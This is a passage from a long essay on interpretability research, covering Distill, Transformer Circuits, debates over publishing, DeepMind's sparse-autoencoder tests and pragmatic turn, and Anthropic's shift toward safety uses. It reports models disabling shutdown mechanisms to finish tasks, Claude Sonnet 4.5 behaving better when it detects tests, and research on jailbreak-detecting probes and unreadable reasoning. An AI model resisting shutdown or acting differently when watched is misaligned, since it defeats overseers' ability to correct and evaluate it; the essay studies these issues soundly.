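Distill's editors were volunteers, and helping one author could take them 20 to 80 hours. An editor who had spent weeks helping an author then had to decide whether to reject the article. The editors also wrote much of what Distill published. Some critics saw this as a kind of corruption, so the editors held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value. Several volunteers burned out. The editors concluded that most authors would do better to publish their work themselves.

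Distill came close to testing the incentive claim. If researchers neglect explanation because it earns no credit, a journal that offers credit should attract more of it. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* lists only 13 papers for that year. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the claim, because by the editors' own account Distill never changed how conservative institutions give credit. Authors still had little to gain from a Distill article, which might take longer to write than an ordinary paper.

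### Papers, notes and "lab meetings"

Several of the people behind the Distill thread moved to Anthropic and kept publishing in a similar way. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website that began in December 2021, contains long papers with interactive figures, informal notes, exercises, videos and descriptions of software. In May 2023 the team added short updates, which now appear in many months. In the first, *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, the team asks readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper. Some of the results are too minor for the team ever to write a paper about.

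The format suits mixed results. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes a change to sparse autoencoders, which normally list the active features for every token, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of items to read. The researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and trained the autoencoder on the average. A language model then judged the features. It could pick the right turn out of ten 74 per cent of the time using the new features, against 95 per cent using the ordinary ones, but it preferred the new features as a description of the turn in 77 per cent of comparisons. A conference reviewer who expects a new method to outperform existing ones might well have rejected this work.

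Self-publishing is also fast. In 2026 the team published a paper on the J-lens, a tool for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Someone then improved the tool in a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about the risks of AI. By October, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme had added further improvements. Anthropic announced them in a three-paragraph note with links to another LessWrong post, the code and an interactive demonstration.

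### Two communities studying the same models

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the split between forum posts and conference papers to two groups of researchers. The older group works in natural language processing. By 2016 its members were studying what neural networks learn about grammar, and in 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular at the ACL conferences.

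The newer group started in computer vision, where "interpretability" mostly meant highlighting the pixels that had influenced a prediction. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his study of circuits from that work. In 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models. Their approach had been new in computer vision, but researchers in language processing were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

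Many who joined them came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, because they thought language models might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that each side misread the other. The newcomers may have thought that language researchers stayed away from the forums for lack of interest, when many did not know the forums existed.

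The word "mechanistic" now has four meanings:

| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research by the newer community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. This work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, but it is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense only if the researcher also changes those activations and shows that the model's choice of verb changes with them. In the narrow cultural sense, whether the work is mechanistic depends on who the researcher is. Jacob Andreas, whom Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, wrote that the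 difference seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network".

### Rediscovered work

The separation led people to miss earlier research. *Activation patching* means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes, as the ROME paper did with the sentence about the Space Needle. Neel Nanda's popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credits the technique to the 2022 ROME paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found it in two papers from 2020. The guide also classes activation patching as mechanistic, although it classes ROME as non-mechanistic.

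Some of the missed work had shown that probe results can mislead. Language researchers had found that, in badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's activations, so a probe's success means little without a baseline. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that many of the old objections to probes also apply to sparse autoencoders. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, complained that a new paper on controlling models through their internal representations ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

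Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, so they may notice its uncited papers more readily than the newcomers'. But they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Students wanted to work on "mechanistic" interpretability and charities funded it with millions of dollars in grants, so many language researchers adopted the label. In this case money and status drew people towards interpretability, the opposite of what the incentive claim would predict.

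The groups have since moved closer. BlackboxNLP held a panel on the divide in 2023, and ACL dropped restrictions on preprints that had discouraged some of the newer community from submitting. Researchers from the older group spoke at a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML in 2024, and by 2026 a workshop on the subject was attracting hundreds of submissions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several safety organisations and universities including MIT and Harvard. It appeared online eight months before it was published in a peer-reviewed journal.

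### What authors gain and lose

Distill's editors argued that authors can get better criticism by sending drafts to colleagues than by submitting to a journal. Colleagues reply faster, and they are trying to help someone they know rather than deciding whether to accept a paper. But they have probably read the same things as the author. If everyone in a group has missed the same five years of research, their comments won't reveal the gap, whereas a reviewer from BlackboxNLP might notice it.

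Peer review does not guarantee sound methods either. Many of the early probing studies that lacked proper baselines were conference papers, and only later research exposed the problem. It helped that the critics and the researchers they criticised read the same literature.

Publishing on the web is particularly useful for interpretability because interactive figures can let readers look at examples that the researchers did not choose. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, point out that young sciences often depend on qualitative results. Biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. But researchers can easily choose which qualitative evidence to show, and a reader who sees five striking examples of a neuron's behaviour can't tell how many dull ones were left out.

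The clearest disadvantage of publishing outside journals and conferences is the loss of academic credit. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, write that blog posts usually don't count as research in traditional academia, however good they are. This matters less to a salaried researcher at Anthropic than to a PhD student who needs publications to get a job. Academics who collaborate with a company may also find that readers credit the company with work published on its website. Distill was a neutral venue, unlike the Transformer Circuits Thread.

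### Whether to publish at all

Hobbhahn and Chan mainly asked whether researchers should keep some interpretability research to themselves, since it might help people build stronger models, which could be dangerous. They thought an attempt to make a network more interpretable might also make it more capable, though they knew of no case where it had. Interpretability tools might help developers find and fix a model's weaknesses faster. A finding might also give someone else an idea for a better design, and they knew of two papers whose authors confirmed that this had happened.

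Both papers drew on Anthropic's 2022 research on *induction heads*, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict whatever followed it. For example, they help the model predict "B" after "A B A B A".

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) wanted an alternative to attention, which compares every token with the others, so that a text twice as long takes about four times the computation. A *state space model* instead keeps a running summary of the text, x, and updates it with each new token, u:

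xᵢ = A·xᵢ₋₁ + B·uᵢ

where A and B are tables of numbers that determine what the model keeps and what it adds. Such models are cheaper on long texts, but they were worse at predicting language. To find out why, the team used two small tasks based on the induction-head research. In one of them the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". Attention was right every time, while the better of two existing state space models managed 86 per cent, and only 36 per cent on the other task.

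The team concluded that state space models could not reliably recall what had followed a particular token or compare tokens that were far apart, so they designed a layer called H3 to do both. In a sequence where "2" follows "a", H3's first part stores the "a", and a multiplication then passes the "2" to the second part, which stores it. When "a" appears again, another multiplication releases the "2". H3 scored 99.8 per cent on this task and 100 per cent on the other.

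It also did better on real text. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model (about 125 million weights) | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces, an earlier design | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6. Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap between the earlier design and the transformer. With two attention layers, H3 beat the transformer by 1.0, but the earlier design also beat the transformer by 0.8 when given the same two layers. Most of H3's advantage over the transformer therefore came from mixing the two kinds of layer, and little came from what the team had learned about induction heads.

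Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy*, using harder versions of the same tasks to guide the design. Hyena matched a transformer of 335 million weights with 20 per cent less training compute, and on texts of 64,000 tokens it ran 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention. The Stanford group that had developed H3 then trained 17 models of various designs from scratch. Models of the H3 and Hyena type had passed the small tasks, but those tasks were too easy, and Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) reported that the models still struggled with recall on real language.

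### Arguments for openness and secrecy

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case how widely to share a finding. Researchers could first show it to a few trusted people, then post it on a forum where many readers care about safety, then on a preprint site, and finally submit it to a conference. Because nobody can withdraw a finding once it is online, a new insight into how transformers work in general calls for more caution than another example of a known kind of circuit.

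Several people who replied to Hobbhahn and Chan thought this was too cautious. Far more people work on making models stronger than on interpreting them, so a published finding adds proportionally more to the smaller field. One commenter quoted the argument that interpretability needs good software as well as insights, and that software improves when thousands of people use it and complain about it, which they can't do if it is kept secret.

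Others replied that the imbalance in numbers is the danger. If a finding could serve either purpose, the larger group will probably exploit it first, especially since making models stronger seems easier than making them safe. Nate Soares favoured a large community that shared its research internally but not with the rest of the world. This seems hard to do in practice. When asked how to share findings beyond a single organisation, one supporter of secrecy could suggest nothing better than keeping them within one research group.

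Nanda thought that what researchers chose to study mattered more than where they published it. He wanted to avoid a field "where the goal is to make a number go up", and said he would be sad if improving models became the way to gain status in it. His view is nearly the opposite of leaderboard culture. Stephen Casper added that many interpretability methods make a network perform worse, and that these might be especially important to publish. Anyone who accepts that interpretability trades off against performance has less reason to fear that interpretable designs will speed up AI progress.

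The main test case was H3, which the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented as a real example of a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical. Chan replied that other researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that as far as he knew, none had contributed to the best models. He also warned against taking much comfort from this, because a single exception could have a very large effect. His answer is now somewhat out of date, because Mamba, a later design that Dao co-developed, builds on H3, and companies including Nvidia have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. It is hard to say how much the study of induction heads contributed to these models.

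The case for keeping interpretability findings secret rests largely on the fear that they could help people build better models, which critics of the field say they don't do. H3 could be cited both as a reason for secrecy and as evidence that interpretability is useful, since a study of the field's influence would count it as a success.

The two views are compatible if the methods are weak now but will improve. Hobbhahn and Chan expect better tools to help with safety and performance in roughly equal measure, so the lack of performance gains so far may only show that the tools are not yet much use for safety either. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) rejects the complaint altogether, arguing that close study of attention has already led to many fundamental improvements in models. But it counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, and under such a broad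 definition, a policy of withholding risky findings would have to cover much of ordinary machine learning.

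## Google DeepMind: from reverse engineering to measurable tasks

In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind listed the two main goals of its interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. To find out whether sparse autoencoders, its main tool, were useful, the team compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods usually did better. By the end of 2025, the team had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks and was calling on other researchers to do the same.

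### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a language model. It is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer stores a very large number of overlapping features. If that is right, the layer's activations for any one token should be the sum of a few of those features, and the SAE is trained to identify which ones.

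Its first part, the *encoder*, turns the activations x into a much longer list, f, with one number for each feature in a dictionary. The second part, the *decoder*, tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

W and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is one feature's pattern of activations, so the rebuilt activations x̂ are a sum of patterns, each multiplied by its strength in f. Training minimises

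loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, weighted by λ, which pushes the SAE to use fewer features at once. Some designs, including one of DeepMind's, penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength.

In the earlier example, two neurons represented cats, cars and teapots, and a picture with a cat and a car produced activations of 0.5 and 0.87. The decoder can rebuild these exactly as one cat plus one car. But the three patterns add up to zero, so two cats, two cars and a teapot would give the same activations. Both answers have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the correct first answer.

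Real dictionaries are far larger. The team trained some with about 131,000 features for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 3,584 activations per token in that layer. Unlike Guide Labs with Steerling, the team did not choose the features in advance. Researchers or another language model read the passages on which a feature is active and try to describe what those passages have in common.

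### A year of better reconstructions

In October 2023, Anthropic reported that an SAE had extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. If the method had worked well on large models, it would have given researchers a readable version of any activation and made most other interpretability research easier. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 trying to achieve this, and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features.

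This score went up, but nobody knew how useful the improvement was. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also describes coming to doubt that reconstruction error was a good guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues later showed how misleading this score could be in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They made artificial data from features they had chosen, then checked whether SAEs could recover them. Three of the four leading designs captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. Interpretability researchers had been competing on this score, much as leaderboard entrants do,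 but it was a poor measure of what they wanted.

### The test on harmful prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how SAEs performed on the practical task of detecting harmful user requests, even when the prompt contained a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. They compared two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, whereas a sparse SAE probe uses only a few of the SAE's features.

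The team expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can draw on thousands of activations and may pick up spurious patterns in its training data, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have to rely on relevant ones. The researchers trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

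The team scored each probe by the chance that it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features, an SAE probe did well on the training prompts and new prompts of the same type, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat transcripts closed only about half of the gap.

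One cause was that the SAE had lost useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations, it scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar types of prompt, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. For a probe that scores 0.999, a drop of 0.048 means ranking about one pair in twenty the wrong way round, instead of one in a thousand. But some of the gap might have a different cause. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not give a good sparse probe.

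SAEs helped expose flaws in the data before the comparison began. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences. Doing so presumably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison a little unfair to SAEs. However, a parallel project found similar errors without an SAE, by examining the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

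One task on one model is weak evidence for abandoning a method, and Smith and colleagues say they would not have changed course because of it alone. Other groups had also got poor results when they used SAEs to probe models, steer them and remove knowledge from them. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task where they clearly beat simple methods. The evidence on steering is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions both AxBench, a benchmark on which simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and a later paper that reports the opposite.

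Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, though they did not call them useless. According to Nanda, SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use SAEs in this exploratory way in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, to look for the causes of bad outputs. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs and related tools for outside researchers, nine months after the team had stopped treating SAE research as a priority.

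Others want SAE research to continue. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga argues that people can fully understand how a language model thinks only by finding the concepts it uses, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. But agarriga also admits that SAEs were no help at all in their own interpretability research.

### Proxy tasks, simple methods and time limits

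In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team published its case for what it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. The team wants a good outcome from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Nobody could test a method on AGI, so the team proposed that researchers pick a "North Star", a meaningful step towards that goal, and then a *proxy task*, a measurement on today's models that should improve only if they are getting closer. Proxy tasks include uncovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

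Researchers need such tasks mainly because they easily fool themselves. In a podcast interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Nanda gave the example of ROME, whose developers also edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even gave directions to Rome when someone asked how to get to the tower, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. But later researchers found that if a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". This suggested that the edit had probably drowned out the old fact without removing it, which the question about directions could not reveal.

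The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, or training a probe, and inventing something more elaborate only when these fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity for a limited time, which the team aims to keep to two weeks. They should then find a task that confirms they have learned something real. If they can't, they should drop the project or extend it once. The team would allow longer for inherently slow research, such as developing new model designs.

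These rules also broadened what the team counts as its subject. It used to want research that looked inside a model in order to understand it, but now research can qualify by either working with the model's internals or aiming to understand it. The team's subject therefore includes changing a model's behaviour through its activations, even if nobody learns how the model works, and explaining its behaviour from its written output alone. Head counts are a poor measure of neglect because a company could expand its interpretability team while doing less research on what happens inside its models.

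### Test awareness in Claude, shutdown in Gemini

The team's favourite example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and, by the DeepMind team's account, measured a rate of 0 per cent. But the model had become much better at detecting tests, so it might have behaved well only because it detected these. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts describing a test with those on prompts describing a real conversation. The difference gave them a steering vector for test awareness. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, measured misalignment rose to about 8 per cent.

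This was useful because it made a test that had stopped working informative again. SAEs did no better than the steering vector, which worked without anyone knowing how Claude recognised a test. But not knowing this also makes the 8 per cent harder to interpret, because the vector could have contained something related to bad behaviour and so caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. DeepMind's team thinks this is unlikely but lists it as something to check. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* gives a milder account of the result, in which misaligned behaviour rose in some cases but the model remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

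DeepMind's own example used even simpler methods. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates whether Gemini 2.5 Pro did this to preserve itself. The researchers first read its chain of thought. Gemini reasoned that it had been told to finish the problems and could not do so if it was shut down, or that the shutdown might be a puzzle its user wanted it to solve. The researchers then stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and the resistance disappeared. According to Nanda, Gemini complied even when the prompt said that it would be deleted and replaced. The team ended the investigation there, without examining the model's activations.

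Written reasoning often leaves out what caused an answer, as the experiments with planted hints showed. Here the researchers used Gemini's reasoning only to form a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the prompt, so their conclusion doesn't depend on that reasoning being accurate. The conclusion may not hold for other models, though. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, which differed substantially in how much they resisted shutdown. DeepMind's team notes that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even after the clearer instruction.

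The method will also be less useful for models that write down less of their reasoning. In a 2026 post, Nanda and others reported that GPT-6 Astra could do about seven arithmetic steps in a row in a single pass through the network, without writing anything down, compared with about four for the next best models.

### Results since the change

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved most of its effort away from SAEs, and that one of its key goals now is to prepare for models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed the team's probes for flagging attempts at misuse. These take little compute to run, and Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. The team has also built AI agents that report how a change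 in training has altered a model's behaviour, and several alignment projects at the company have used them.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-related properties to the combination of its initial training on text and supervised fine-tuning. The team had expected later stages such as reinforcement learning to matter more. This is a finding about causes, but it came from training a model and observing its behaviour rather than from analysing its internal computation.

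The most ambitious published result concerns DiffusionGemma, a Google model that, like Steerling, revises a whole block of text in repeated steps. Between steps it passes on lists of numbers as well as tokens, so it might do much of its reasoning in a form nobody can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) measures the model's *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read.

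| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the lists are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the lists are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The figure of 28.6 assumes 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it seven to ten times as opaque as Gemma 4. How opaque it is depends mostly on whether anyone can read the lists. To find out, the researchers kept only the information about tokens the model gave a probability of at least 3 per cent. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens they kept were the final word at that position, a similar word, or one that ended up nearby.

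In this case researchers forced part of a model's computation through a readable channel and performance did not suffer. Engels and colleagues warn that the result relies on details of DiffusionGemma's design, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make a later model more opaque. They also distinguish reading a model's intermediate states from understanding how it gets from one to the next. Understanding these transitions is harder for a diffusion model, because every token in a block can change at every step and later words can influence earlier ones. They offer case studies of the transitions but no overall measure, and they made most progress on reading the states, which was easier to quantify.

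### Is basic understanding the neglected part?

The team thinks researchers do more curiosity-driven basic science than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. It would like the next researcher to choose something more practical, though it does not want basic research to stop. Its members disagree about how much basic research there should be. Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability attracts too many people compared with other safety research, partly because its puzzles are appealing and it is unusually easy to learn. The count of conference papers fits this, with far more on interpretability than on AI control. But the count doesn't separate basic from practical research, and the team says it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

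Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that asking for a route to impact in advance steers people away from important discoveries. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world before developing them. A two-week limit would not have suited Darwin, who worked on natural selection for about twenty years before publishing it. But these examples of success don't show how many other people spent twenty years on work that led nowhere. Another commenter objected that the vast majority of progress comes from the kind of modest improvements Ngo was criticising.

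Ngo also said that AI researchers in the field's first decades were trying to understand cognition, and that the rise of deep learning put that quest on hold in favour of "more legible metrics". On this view, the team's insistence on measurable tasks repeats within interpretability the wider field's earlier shift from understanding to benchmarks.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on weight-sparse transformers, made the case for ambitious interpretability in late 2025. He compared simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know about. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will fail on a new kind of model. The 8 per cent figure for Claude illustrates his point, since someone who understood the steering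 vector could say whether it had caused any of the misbehaviour. His own research partly answers the complaint that ambitious work lacks feedback, because DeepMind's team would accept the successful prediction about the bracket-counting circuit as a proxy task. Researchers still disagree about whether such explanations will ever cover the behaviour of a large model.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that they won't, and that the mechanistic programme was misguided from the start. In their view, a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and any description short enough for a person to grasp would leave out most of what the model does. They recommended working from the top down, starting with how a model represents broad concepts, much as meteorologists study storms without tracking each molecule. Hendrycks had helped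 develop methods of this kind, so he had a stake in the argument, but he had also been sceptical of mechanistic work for years before DeepMind's results.

Their argument counts heavily against a complete explanation of a large model but much less against partial ones. Nanda answered a similar objection by saying that cells are tiny compared with bodies, yet many cancer treatments depend on knowing what happens in cells. His team thinks networks have some clear structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It also thinks researchers have made little progress on understanding these rules of thumb.

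There may be a bigger gap in the study of model behaviour. In 2023, Ari Holtzman and colleagues argued that researchers had more and more benchmarks to measure what language models achieve, but few explanations of what the models do to achieve it. They wanted a systematic science of model behaviour, which would sort behaviours into categories that explain performance across many tasks and identify what mechanistic researchers need to explain. The shutdown study is a small part of such a science because it explains why Gemini acted as it did, but it would not count as reverse engineering or as an attempt to raise a score.

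### Could proxy tasks become leaderboards?

A critic objected in 2026 that the new approach would displace efforts to understand models. An interpretability project can teach people about a model, improve a measured result, or do both. Working with a model's internals is laborious, and under the team's rules such work has to compete with simpler methods. The critic expects only projects that beat those methods to survive, whether or not they teach anyone anything, until people recognise only better scores as progress.

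The team anticipated part of this objection. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it their target, and gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model's reasoning explicitly states that it should lie. Such a detector could score well on a test and miss any strategic deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how their task could diverge from their real goal, and to change the task when it does. It also says that a proxy task can measure understanding directly, for example by testing a surprising prediction. Gao's kind of research could continue under this rule, so the critic's two kinds of progress need not conflict as often as the objection assumes.

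This reply is reasonable for a single team whose members are honest with themselves, but it would be harder to apply across a whole field. If each group chooses its own proxy task and may replace it, outsiders can't compare results as they can on a leaderboard, and a group could settle on a task that makes its method look good. If the field agrees on common tasks, outsiders can compare results again, but groups will again be tempted to optimize for the score.

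The team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. But Shah and Farquhar write that DeepMind's safety group as a whole now focuses more on getting its work into production. That shift suits the company, but one would also expect it from people who think dangerous AI may arrive soon, so it doesn't show which motive mattered more.

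Shared tests are already appearing. Even Nanda, who had not wanted the field to chase scores, has helped introduce one called WorkspaceBench, which has 3,356 questions in 27 groups. It measures how well tools that translate activations into text can recover the intermediate results of a model's computation. This is much closer to measuring understanding than reconstruction error was, and should make it easier to detect tools that produce plausible nonsense. But each question needs a known answer, so such a test will mostly cover computations that researchers can already work out in some other way.

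## Anthropic: from full reverse engineering to safety uses

A year after Google DeepMind's team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks, Anthropic's team moved in the same direction. Anthropic sells some of the strongest language models, and interpretability has been central to its plans since its founders left OpenAI. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

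### Amodei's argument

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the public case for the older goal in April 2025. *The Urgency of Interpretability* argued that people should try to understand AI systems before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful. It starts from the point that nobody writes the mechanisms inside a language model the way a programmer writes a video game character's lines. Developers set the conditions for training, and the mechanisms grow, somewhat as a plant does.

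Amodei then argues that this opacity hides risks. A model might learn to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it, and a deceptive model could behave well in tests. He compares relying on such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. Opacity also prolongs the dispute about how serious these risks are, because nobody can detect deceptive reasoning inside a model. It makes misuse hard to prevent too, because developers can find jailbreaks only by trial and error. They might block them systematically if they could see what knowledge a model contains.

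His next premise is that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He would also bet strongly that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. By these estimates, the powerful systems could arrive at least three years before the means to diagnose them. He concludes that people should put more effort into interpretability, and adds that partial progress is worthwhile because each advance lets them diagnose more problems.

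The claim is that interpretability is neglected relative to the speed of capability progress, so the healthy number of interpretability papers does not refute it. But it also depends on the premise that more effort would bring the scanner much closer, and Amodei's evidence for that was weaker. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He also described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams found it, some making good use of interpretability tools, but finding a planted flaw is far short of a general check-up.

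Anthropic's position is also awkward because it builds some of the models that interpretability has to catch up with. Amodei answers that nobody can stop the technology, but people can steer it. Readers who think companies could slow down will find his argument less persuasive, because slower model development would also help interpretability catch up.

### Requests to companies and governments

Amodei urged rival laboratories to spend more on interpretability, and warned that Anthropic would otherwise try to use its lead to profit in industries that need explanations, such as mortgage lending, where lenders must by law be able to explain their decisions. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, which The Information reported in November 2026, suggest that OpenAI now sees the value of such work. The break-ins by its own agents probably did more to persuade it than essays such as Amodei's.

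He also wanted more academics to join, since they could do much of the research without huge computers. He was troubled by reports that ICML had rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on what seemed to be a pretext. If accurate, the reports would support the claim that academic institutions discourage this research, but the popularity of such workshops by 2026 suggests that any discouragement had a limited effect.

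Amodei wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed a legal duty to scan models, because nobody could yet say what such a law should require. He also favoured controls on exporting AI chips to China. He thought these could give democracies a lead of a year or two and let them use part of that time to work on interpretability. The controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in them.

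In July 2025 the White House's *AI Action Plan* directed DARPA to launch a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. It also called for the next national plan for AI research to prioritise these subjects. ARI, an AI policy group, described this investment as central to the plan. Yet AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) listed interpretability among the gaps the plan had overlooked.

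Both readings have some merit, because the plan mentioned interpretability but specified no funding for it, and agencies depend on Congress for their budgets. Six months later, in its charter for a hearing on the plan, the House Science Committee (2026) was still asking what might hinder the recommendations and how Congress could support them. The plan is good evidence that interpretability had become respectable in Washington, but it does not show how much the government spent. DARPA's earlier programme on explainable AI remains the clearer example of public funding.

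### Tracing one answer through Claude

A month before Amodei's essay, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the most detailed product of the reverse-engineering programme. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of the steps a model takes to get from one particular prompt to the next word.

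The neurons of a language model seemed too tangled to use as the boxes in such a diagram, so the researchers trained a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the MLP layers. It learns to imitate what the MLP layers compute, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations. Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers add *error nodes* for each prompt, which make up the difference but which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed.

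With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network:

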